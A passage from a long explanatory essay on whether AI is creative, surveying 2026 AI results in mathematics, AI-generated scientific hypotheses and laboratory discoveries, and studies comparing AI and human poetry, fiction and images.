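Some of the year's answers were surprising in themselves, including the exponent 9/4 and the answer to a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007. They asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult the right table of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could, the opposite of what most specialists expected. A model that merely repeated the opinions in its training data would have leaned toward answering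 no.

### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

A single counterexample can refute a conjecture, and a machine could find one by testing enormous numbers of candidates. If most of AI's results were of this kind, they would be stronger evidence of computers' speed than of creativity.

The idea was reasonable in the summer. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers, a Fields medallist, observed that AI had found counterexamples in almost all of the most famous problems it had solved by then. One disproved the unit-distance conjecture. Another was the first example of a non-sofic group. Specialists had wanted such an example for years because nobody knew whether every group was sofic, which roughly means that finite systems can imitate the group.

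Later counts don't support it. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 October results (21%) as counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. This second count is more useful because it includes a human baseline, which is needed to judge whether the AI share is high or low.

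The most famous results since August are also mostly proofs, including those of the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as a warm-up for the question of whether P equals NP. Valiant's conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for a very large table, but Valiant conjectured that no small arrangement of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Trying many examples could never prove this, because a proof has to exclude every small arrangement.

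Gowers also points out that "counterexample" is harder to define than it looks. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this means there is some N beyond which no odd number is an exception. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that exceptions go on forever, with N as the counterexample. Nobody would describe it that way, because Vinogradov's work went into the sums of primes and N was incidental. Gowers focuses on which object the mathematician really had to look for.

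His point also applies in reverse. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is counted as a proof, but the breakthrough was constructing a strange object with the right properties, much as someone looking for a counterexample would. The counts show that AI doesn't mainly refute conjectures, but they don't show whether it is better at constructing objects than at other kinds of mathematical reasoning.

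### Who asks the questions and who understands the answers

People had posed nearly all of these problems, and many mathematicians think that much of the creativity lies in posing problems. Nicholas Williams, in the collection that includes Sauer's reaction, says that mathematicians also have to think about "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource that the community has built up over decades or centuries, and that gets its value from people. On that view, OpenAI used up some of a resource that it had not helped to create.

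The existing tests don't measure whether AI could add new ideas to mathematics. First Proof, a project by mathematicians, sets AI problems from current research. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems right in the second batch, in June. But the First Proof team says it has no test for whether a system can come up with new conjectures or definitions. Proofs are comparatively easy to grade, but there is no mark scheme for definitions, and mathematicians may need years to find out whether a definition was a good one.

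In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis, a former mathematician, writes that his second-best theorem is "shockingly easy to prove" and takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. His account suggests that giving a machine those preliminaries and asking for the proof would leave most of his contribution untested.

A related objection is that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not theorems. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Bessis opens his essay with a similar line from the geometer William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

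He also gives an example of how a theorem can hinder further work. He announced his best result in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote down the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would develop it into a theory, but claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic may now have removed that incentive for hundreds of problems at once.

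This objection concerns the value of the results more than their novelty. A correct proof can be new even if nobody understands it. But the usual definition of creativity requires value as well as originality, and someone who thinks mathematics exists to give people insight will see little value in 17 million lines of Lean, at least until someone explains them.

AI is also helping to explain the proofs. Four mathematicians have already written a readable account of the AI proof of a 2009 conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. The Riemann proof is harder to explain. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to it, which reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in traditional language. As of late November, the guide did not contain a full proof of any of them. Aaronson expects people to need years to rebuild the ideas for themselves.

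There is much less evidence that AI can find worthwhile questions than that it can answer them. In August Anthropic published a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had been asked to try the hypothesis itself. It failed, but found the theorem along the way, offered to write it up, and recommended that a number theorist check it. The paper (Claude, 2026) lists Claude as its sole author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Noticing that a failed attempt had turned up something worth reporting is a modest version of what Fleming did. But Claude was working on the most famous question in mathematics, where almost any progress would have been worth reporting.

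Better evidence would be a conjecture or definition that a model proposed and mathematicians then chose to work on for years, as Moshkovitz did with Khot's conjecture. Models have been able to do mathematics at this level for less than a year, so this has not had time to happen.

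## What AI has contributed to the empirical sciences

A proof checker can settle whether a mathematical argument is right, but testing an idea in biology, chemistry or most of physics requires an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. Researchers have therefore mostly judged AI's scientific ideas by asking experts to assess them before anyone tests them.

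### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

The best-known early comparison of human and AI research ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They had 49 specialists in language processing write one research idea each, and built an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide where each came from, and 79 specialists reviewed them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the AI ideas 5.64. The human ideas may not have been very good, since most of the writers thought of them on the spot.

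A year later, the same three researchers had people carry out some of the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each received an idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing whose ideas they were. Between the two stages, the overall score fell by about 0.6 points for the human ideas and about two points for the AI ideas. The AI ideas had started roughly 0.8 points ahead and finished roughly 0.6 behind, but with 43 projects, that final gap is too small to show that the human ideas were better. The larger drop does show that the early ratings of the AI ideas were too high, as an idea can look original on paper when nobody has yet found out why it doesn't work.

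These studies are out of date, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old. They also concerned AI research, where a project needs little more than a computer.

### What scientists thought of AI hypotheses about their own work

Bao and colleagues ran a much larger survey. They invited researchers to rate hypotheses that AI had generated about the puzzles in their own preprints, which are papers posted before a journal has reviewed them. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, about two-thirds of them in biology, a fifth in medicine, and the rest in the social sciences and chemistry.

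A language model extracted the puzzle, the factual background and the authors' hypotheses from each paper. The researchers threw out any puzzle or background that came too close to those hypotheses. They then gave 26 models the puzzle and background, and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated. The researchers left out papers from the preprint site arXiv because they are standard training data, and a model might have memorized the hypotheses.

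Each author received five of the AI hypotheses, chosen to differ in meaning, and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they were to pursue it. Bao and colleagues removed careless answers, which left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of the 6,749 scientists who took part.

The title of *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* refers partly to null hypotheses, which propose that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Bao and colleagues looked for cases where the scientist actually predicted no effect, such as a hypothesis that a popular supplement does nothing for memory. Human authors made such predictions in only 0.8% of papers, and every model, including one that could search the web, made them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did.

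One likely cause is that journals mostly publish positive findings, so the training text contains few negative ones. Bao and colleagues also considered whether training models to please people had made them too agreeable, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The authors also had the advantage of preliminary results that the models never saw. The finding partly fits Wolf's complaint about yes-men, but scientists themselves rarely propose null hypotheses, so a model could match them in this respect and still be a poor source of ideas.

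In these ratings, an extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a score that reaches 1 when two texts match in meaning. Hypotheses that scored 0.2 higher were rated about 0.7 points more probable and 0.6 points less novel, and scientists were more willing to pursue them despite the lower novelty ratings.

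Biologists and medical researchers gave probability the most weight, presumably because they lose so much when an experiment fails. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the AI hypotheses, though they rated the hypotheses no lower. If a model produced a strange and important hypothesis, the people best placed to test it might well decide not to pursue it.

Language models make poor substitutes for these judges. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating instructions as the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. Scientists gave weak ideas very low marks, while the models rated almost everything a little above the middle. The models also preferred AI's work. For novelty, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and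 the authors' own hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. These findings are a reason for caution about the night-science experiment, which relied on AI judges.

Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it did better. Given two biological hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, it picked the one the scientist thought more novel 69% of the time. By comparison, they found that independent reviewers of conference papers agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time. Those reviewers were judging whole papers, so the model isn't necessarily a better judge than they are. But at least some of what scientists mean by a novel idea is regular enough for a machine to learn.

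The scientists knew that every hypothesis came from AI, so some of the low ratings may express distrust of AI in general. They did not rate their own hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether the AI ones were better or worse than theirs. Nobody tested the hypotheses either, which is a serious gap given the results of the execution study. Each model also had only one try and could not criticise and revise its answer. The models that Bao and colleagues name date from 2025 or earlier, before AI could do the mathematics of autumn 2026, so it is unclear whether today's models still so rarely propose null hypotheses.

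### A pattern beside a known enzyme

Scientists have tested some of AI's ideas in the laboratory. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave only high-level direction.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, all at Anthropic, searched for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They explain that ordinary search software looks for features specified in advance, so it misses oddities nobody anticipated. A human expert might notice these in the raw sequences, but there are billions of sequences to read. The team wanted to know whether a language model could read them instead.

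Zhang Mengran (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a search that began with a single prompt from people asking Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents then worked in parallel for 21 hours, narrowing nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared the enzyme with known families, searched the literature and passed the case to people for review.

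Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic presented the DNA around it as new. That DNA contains an array of repeating units, each about 200 letters long, and a partner gene whose function is unknown. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the array is highly active during an infection of *Staphylococcus* bacteria and produces a set of distinct short RNAs. The company compared the system to CRISPR because CRISPR also has an array of repeats and uses short RNAs to guide an enzyme to its target. But the scientists have not shown what the new system does, or that it can edit genes.

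The history of CRISPR gives an idea of how much work remains on Claude's finding, which is a little past the stage CRISPR research had reached in 1987. That year, Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues described the repeats in a bacterium and wrote that their biological significance was unknown. Experiments showed in 2007 that the repeats protect bacteria against viruses, and in 2012 Doudna and Charpentier proposed using the system to cut chosen DNA.

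Biologists disagreed about whether that counts as a discovery. In MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, James O'Donnell (2026) reports a widely shared post by a biologist who called finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats "often the easy part". On this view, the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. But Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer who reviewed the material, called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery.

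There was also a dispute about who saw the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found it. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the team's work on these structures to 2022, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) traces the claim to his unpublished doctoral research. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the team had been sharing its research with Claude. *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

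Boden distinguishes ideas that are new in history from ideas that are new to whoever has them. If Mestre's team found the pattern first, Claude's finding was not new in history. It could still have been new to Claude, as calculus was to Leibniz although Newton had found it first, provided that nothing from the conversations reached the model or the people directing it. Yoon and colleagues say the agents' transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They also identify signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about what happened during the 21 hours, but it can't completely rule out that something in the model's training made such a pattern seem worth reporting.

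Whoever was first, noticing the repeats is a small example of what machines cannot do, according to the curiosity argument. People had prompted the agent to find interesting enzymes and had not mentioned repeats beside them. It still had much more guidance than Fleming, since they had told it which family of enzymes to search and that anything unusual would be welcome.

### An answer that a laboratory already had

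Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini model, attracted similar attention in February 2025. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament ranks the hypotheses. The system then revises the best ones and enters them again. It is a generate-and-test system in which language models do most of the testing before laboratory experiments begin.

José Penadés of Imperial College London asked an AI system how the same pieces of DNA had ended up in many different species of bacteria. These pieces travel between bacteria in shells like those of viruses. They can make the shell, but they need a virus's tail to attach to a new bacterium, and a given tail fits only some kinds of bacteria.

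Within two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that the pieces use tails from several different viruses and so can enter different hosts. The Imperial team had found the same thing after years of experiments but had not yet published it. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system's input included a 2023 paper by the same team, whose title already said that these pieces of DNA steal viral tails to spread. At that time, the researchers thought that a piece of DNA could take a tail only from a virus infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, "but in different bits", and that the system put the bits together. The system may have reached the answer because it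 did not apply a limit that the researchers had taken for granted, though it is hard to say whether it rejected that limit or just did not take it into account.

Language models seem to lean heavily on one or two papers when they generate research ideas from a larger set. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of eight machine learning papers and asked for research ideas. They then removed each paper in turn to see how much it had affected the idea. In 79.3% of ideas, just one or two papers had the most influence on all four parts, from the motivation to the plan for testing the idea.

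The laboratory evidence in this case is solid, but people had produced all of it before the co-scientist began. That made the case a fair test of whether the system could reach a correct answer that nobody had published. Still, people chose the question, and one success does not show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

### Proteins made to order

The best laboratory results come from a task with a clearer test. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had designed minibinders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

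A protein of 60 amino acids has 20⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, possible sequences, and almost none of them would bind to a given target, so chance alone could not have produced these results. The models designed the proteins from scratch rather than copying natural binders. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that a model's output can be new or good but not both.

People chose the targets and made and measured the proteins. They had also created the field. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and researchers have since built specialised programs that propose protein shapes and predict which will bind. Claude took over decisions that an experienced designer would usually make. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* similarly describes the benefit as a reduction in the time and computational expertise needed. In Boden's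 terms this is exploration, because the work produced new proteins using existing methods and judged them by an existing standard.

Some AI systems use experimental results to decide what to try next. Ali Essam Ghareeb and colleagues at FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, described one called Robin in *Nature* in May 2026. Its task was to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping retinal cells clear away debris. People ran the experiments, while Robin analysed the data and suggested further tests. A second round led to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already prescribed in Japan, which made retinal cells clear more debris in the laboratory. Robin had found a new use for an existing drug, guided by a partly published connection, since biologists had already linked the disease to the enzyme that ripasudil blocks.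 An effect on cells in a laboratory is also weak evidence that a drug will help patients.

Agents have planned research methods too. In the Virtual Lab, language models playing scientists with different specialities worked out how to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* quotes John Pak, a protein scientist whose team had to make the agents' plan work, calling it "quite creative" but not "outrageous or nonsensical". His description is close to the standard definition of creativity, which requires both originality and effectiveness.

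### When the test is unreliable or missing

A 2023 chemistry project is a cautionary example. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, used robots to make materials that computers had predicted would be stable. Its builders reported 41 new compounds in 17 days. Software identified each product by comparing its X-ray scattering pattern with the one expected for the predicted material.

Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab's robots, which could make a material every few hours, had not made any new ones. They thought the product was probably a known compound in about two-thirds of the claimed successes. The predictions gave each kind of atom its own fixed place in the crystal, but in the known compounds some of the atoms share places at random. The X-ray patterns can look similar, and the software misidentified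 the known compounds as new ones.

Some of the most inventive designs in physics have not yet been tested by experiment. In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published the results of a computer search for better detectors of gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from colliding black holes. The search found dozens of designs that outperform the planned next generation of detectors in simulation. The program was not a language model and had no human designs to imitate, so its success supports the case for generating and testing. But nobody has built one of these detectors, and a simulation includes only the sources of error that people have thought to put in. The GPT-5.2 formula that Franceschelli and Musolesi discuss did not need an experiment, because it concerns what an existing theory implies, which a mathematical proof can settle.

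### Discoverer or instrument

According to O'Donnell's article, part of the objection to Anthropic's announcement is that AI companies present their systems as making discoveries themselves rather than as tools like microscopes or supercomputers. Some scientists think this misrepresents how science works, since new knowledge usually comes from many people working together with a growing set of instruments.

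Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that AI already plays a significant part in discovery. In some projects, he says, people do little more than set the objective, prompt the system and supervise it, and may no longer make the main creative contribution. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, sees a difference in kind between AI used as an instrument and AI that does what a researcher does. AlphaFold is an instrument, in Jeannot's view, because people chose the problem, the design and the training objective, whereas a general system that receives an open problem and finds its own way to a solution is doing a researcher's work.

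In the cases above, the difference between an instrument and a researcher looks more like one of degree, with no obvious point where one becomes the other. A-Lab's robots worked from a list of materials to make. In the protein experiment, people fixed the targets and the standard of success but left the designs to Claude. The enzyme search left open even what would count as interesting, though people still chose the family of enzymes.

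Scientists have had similar arguments about credit for human discoveries. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed an odd signal in the charts from a radio telescope that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed. It was the first known pulsar. The 1974 Nobel Prize went to Hewish and another astronomer, Martin Ryle, and many people thought Bell should have shared it. Anyone who agrees believes that noticing an anomaly can be a large part of a discovery, and should hesitate to dismiss what the Claude agent did as routine. But Bell also kept following the signal until she could show that it came from the stars, and then found a second one, whereas the agent checked the literature and handed its pattern over to people, who did the experiments.

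A scientist who takes credit for a discovery also has to defend it, and loses some reputation if it turns out to be wrong or someone else's. When Mestre disputed the enzyme finding, Anthropic had to answer, because Claude has no reputation to lose. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible for the claim, but it doesn't show which parts of the work Claude did.

For working scientists, the more pressing problem may be what happens to their unpublished ideas. Many now discuss these ideas with AI models, and some of the companies that make the models also run laboratories and announce discoveries. Unlike microscope makers, these companies may be able to see what their customers are studying. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic learned anything from Mestre's conversations.

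## What studies of AI art and writing show

No experiment can settle whether a poem is good, so researchers who study AI art ask readers, viewers or experts which work they prefer, whether they think a person made it, or how original it seems. Sometimes they also measure how closely it resembles earlier work. A work can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Poems in the style of famous poets

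The best-known study of AI poetry is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024). It used five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and the first five short poems ChatGPT 3.5 produced in each poet's style. Each of 1,634 readers saw the five real poems and five imitations for one poet and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

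Another 696 people rated a selection of the poems on 14 qualities, using a seven-point scale. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and they scored higher on every other quality except originality, where there was no clear difference. Readers who were told that AI wrote the poems rated them about 0.8 points lower than readers who were told that a poet did.

Porter and Machery think that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. The readers also expected AI to write badly, so they took liking a poem as a sign that a person had written it. Most had little experience of poetry, and nine in ten read it a few times a year at most.

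The computer scientist Ernest Davis read all 50 AI poems and, in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), finds no original thought, metaphor or phrase in them, with one arguable exception, a tale about a greedy merchant who repents. Nearly all the poems have a regular beat and four-line stanzas with simple rhymes, even when they are meant to imitate Walt Whitman, who mostly wrote without either. The readers did badly because they didn't know what to look for. Davis calculated that a simple rule based on stanza and rhyme would have identified about 88% of the poems correctly.

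One of the "AI" poems consisted of lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another began with a stanza by Emily Dickinson. A reader who said a person wrote Chaucer's lines was therefore marked wrong.

Untrained readers can be just as unreliable when judging poems by people. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, in which students commented on thirteen poems without knowing who wrote them. Some praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received.

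### Trained writers against models

If untrained readers are unreliable, it makes sense to ask experts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. All of them got the same instructions, which included 20 extracts from the author's work and a description of the author's style.

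The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of examples. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, trained on that author's complete works except the passages it would have to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

The table gives the odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage, and a ratio below 1 means they favoured the human one.

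| Judges | What they judged | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers | Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Quality of the writing | 1.82 | 5.42 |

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), trained writers preferred human passages to AI passages 82.7% of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on the books of the author it was imitating, they preferred the AI passages 62% of the time. In interviews, some of the writers were shaken to learn that they had preferred AI writing and began to doubt their own taste.

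This is good evidence that AI prose doesn't have to be clumsy, at least over a page or so. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, but just 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had removed much of what made the earlier passages sound like AI, including their clichés. The models tested were well behind today's best.

But the experiment did not test whether a model could think of something to write about. The instructions described in detail what happened in a passage by the real author, and each writer or model had to write that scene in the author's style. Because the author had supplied both the events and the style, a win shows skill in imitation and in writing sentences, but it is little evidence of originality.

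### Stories with a borrowed starting point

Other popular comparisons have the same limitation. More than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz that paired human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI writing, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. *AI or Humans?* (mleddy, 2026) points out that the newspaper had asked the AI to "choose an existing piece of strong writing" and write its own version.

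In August, researchers at Villanova University published a study comparing human and AI short stories in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. The study had 1,682 readers and used three human stories and three that an AI had generated from them, according to The Beijing News (2026). Readers found the AI versions more engaging, according to CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026), and could not reliably tell which stories were which, according to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

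In a preference test, people compare two finished works. To judge which is more original, they also need to know what each one took from earlier work. For example, a listener may rightly prefer a cover version of a song to the original recording, even though the band that covered it did not write the song.

Failing to find a source does not establish originality either. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked their fine-tuned passages for copying with ROUGE-L, a measure that finds the longest series of words two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. For two texts of equal length, the score is the number of words in that series divided by the number in each text, so an exact copy scores 1. Their passages scored between 0.16 and 0.23 against the originals. Scores that low rule out copying at length, but ROUGE-L can't detect a borrowed idea. For example, "Slumber darns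 the frayed cuff of worry" takes its whole image from Shakespeare, but it shares only "the" and "of" with "Sleep knits the ravelled sleeve of care", so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29.

A better approach is to compare a story's features with those of many other stories. *StoryScope* (2026) does this for 10,272 writing prompts, each answered by one person and five language models. It describes each story by 304 narrative features. Using only these features, a program could separate human from AI stories with a score of about 94 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, even after the researchers had edited the stories to remove differences in style. The people also made rarer narrative choices. On average, their stories were at the 71st percentile for rarity, compared with the 49th for the AI stories.

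Rarity is a better measure of originality than preference, though a story can also be rare because it makes no sense. Experts who judge creativity directly have also mostly rated human work higher. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which professional writers applied a set of creativity tests to short stories. Stories by successful authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by the AI models of that time.

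AI fiction may be more conventional than human fiction even when readers can't tell them apart. Whether a book is AI-generated also matters to publishers. In March, Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated.

### Ten unrelated words

Psychologists have also tried to measure creativity without asking anyone's opinion. They often test divergent thinking, which means coming up with many varied answers to an open question. In the Divergent Association Task, a person lists ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer then measures how far apart each pair of words is in meaning, based on how people use them in a large body of text. The score is the average distance times 100. For example, three words with pairwise similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have distances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a score of 80.

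*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several models scored higher than the average person. GPT-4 at its most random setting outscored 72% of people, but no model reached the average score of the top-scoring half of people. GPT-4's word lists were also repetitive. At its ordinary setting, 70% of them contained "microscope", whereas the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%.

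A program can do very well on this test with no creative ability, so the result is easy to overinterpret. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary-like database, and these lists outscored every model they tried. People's scores on the test do correlate with their scores on other creativity tests, probably because people can't pick words at random from a whole dictionary, as a machine can, and have to rely on how widely their own associations range.

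Nakajima and colleagues therefore required the ten words to relate to a given word while still differing from one another. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's words included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random words fail this version of the test because most are unrelated to the given word. Smaller models often did best, while more advanced ones tended to give relevant but less varied words. This suggests that training a model to be more useful may also make it more predictable.

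In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models, the largest with 2.4 trillion parameters. Larger models scored higher on the original word test, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Random words can score highest on that test, so it is hard to know what larger gains would have meant. The researchers found the same pattern when the models wrote film plots, though they scored the plots, like the words, by distance in meaning.

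### Pictures with and without a person's idea

*Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues, 2026) separated the machine's contribution to visual art from the person's. In the study, 27 visual artists and 26 other people looked at abstract shapes, imagined pictures based on them, and drew some of them. An image generator then worked from the same shapes, with either a basic prompt alone or a prompt that also included an idea from one of the participants.

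255 people rated the pictures for originality, vividness and other qualities without knowing who or what had made each one. The artists' pictures scored highest, and those the machine made from the basic prompt scored lowest. Giving the machine a person's idea closed about half the gap between its scores and the artists', and brought its scores almost level with the non-artists'.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023, which they had trained further to make drawings like the participants'. Newer systems might do better, so the ranking may already be out of date. The effect of the borrowed idea suggests that when people find an AI picture creative, much of the credit may belong to whoever wrote the prompt.

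### Whether art needs intention and choice

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known case against AI art in a 2024 essay for *The New Yorker*. He sees art as the result of many choices. Someone who writes a 10,000-word story makes about 10,000 choices, whereas someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100, and the program must fill in the rest. It can average what other writers have done, which makes the story bland, or imitate a particular writer, which makes it derivative. Chiang also argues that a language model has no intention to communicate anything.

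The studies partly support him. The conventional plots in *StoryScope* look like the result of the averaging he describes, and the fine-tuned imitations of living authors are derivative by design. But expert readers often preferred those imitations to good human writing, so derivative work isn't necessarily poor.

One reply is that a person can supply the missing choices. As Chiang acknowledges, the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising them, to get 20 for an exhibition. Keeping about one in 5,000 takes a good deal of judgement. The number of choices is also a poor guide to their importance. Marcel Duchamp made few decisions about the shape of the urinal he submitted to an art exhibition in 1917, but people still argue about the work.

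Selection can even turn an accident into art. Ismayilzada and colleagues cite Gaut's example of someone who knocks over some paint in a studio and happens to make a beautiful and original picture on a canvas. Gaut does not think this person has been creative, because nobody intended the picture. But an artist who later saw what was good about it and hung it on the wall would have made a real choice. This reply shows that people can make art with AI, but because it credits the person, it leaves open whether the machine was creative.

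The other reply, the functionalist one, is that only the work matters, so if a poem moves its readers, it makes no difference whether anyone meant anything by it. Researchers can test whether audiences agree by changing what people believe about a work's origin. In studies of music, they may tell listeners the truth about who or what composed a piece, tell them nothing, or mislead them, according to *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025).

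Studies differ on whether readers are biased against AI writing. The poetry readers gave lower ratings to poems they thought were by AI, and CNN Indonesia reports that people in the Villanova study also valued stories more when they believed a person had written them. But *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between short stories labelled as human (average rating 4.72), labelled as AI (4.52) and not labelled (4.37). The study had only about 250 readers, so it could easily have missed a modest bias against AI.

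Where the penalty exists, it is not necessarily prejudice. A letter of condolence means more from a friend who struggled to write it than from a program that produced the same words. People value some art for a similar reason, partly because somebody wanted to tell them something. A reader who wants a gripping thriller for a train journey may not care about that. Chiang's argument is therefore more persuasive about what some art means to people than about whether a machine could produce a new and good work.

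### Authorship in copyright law

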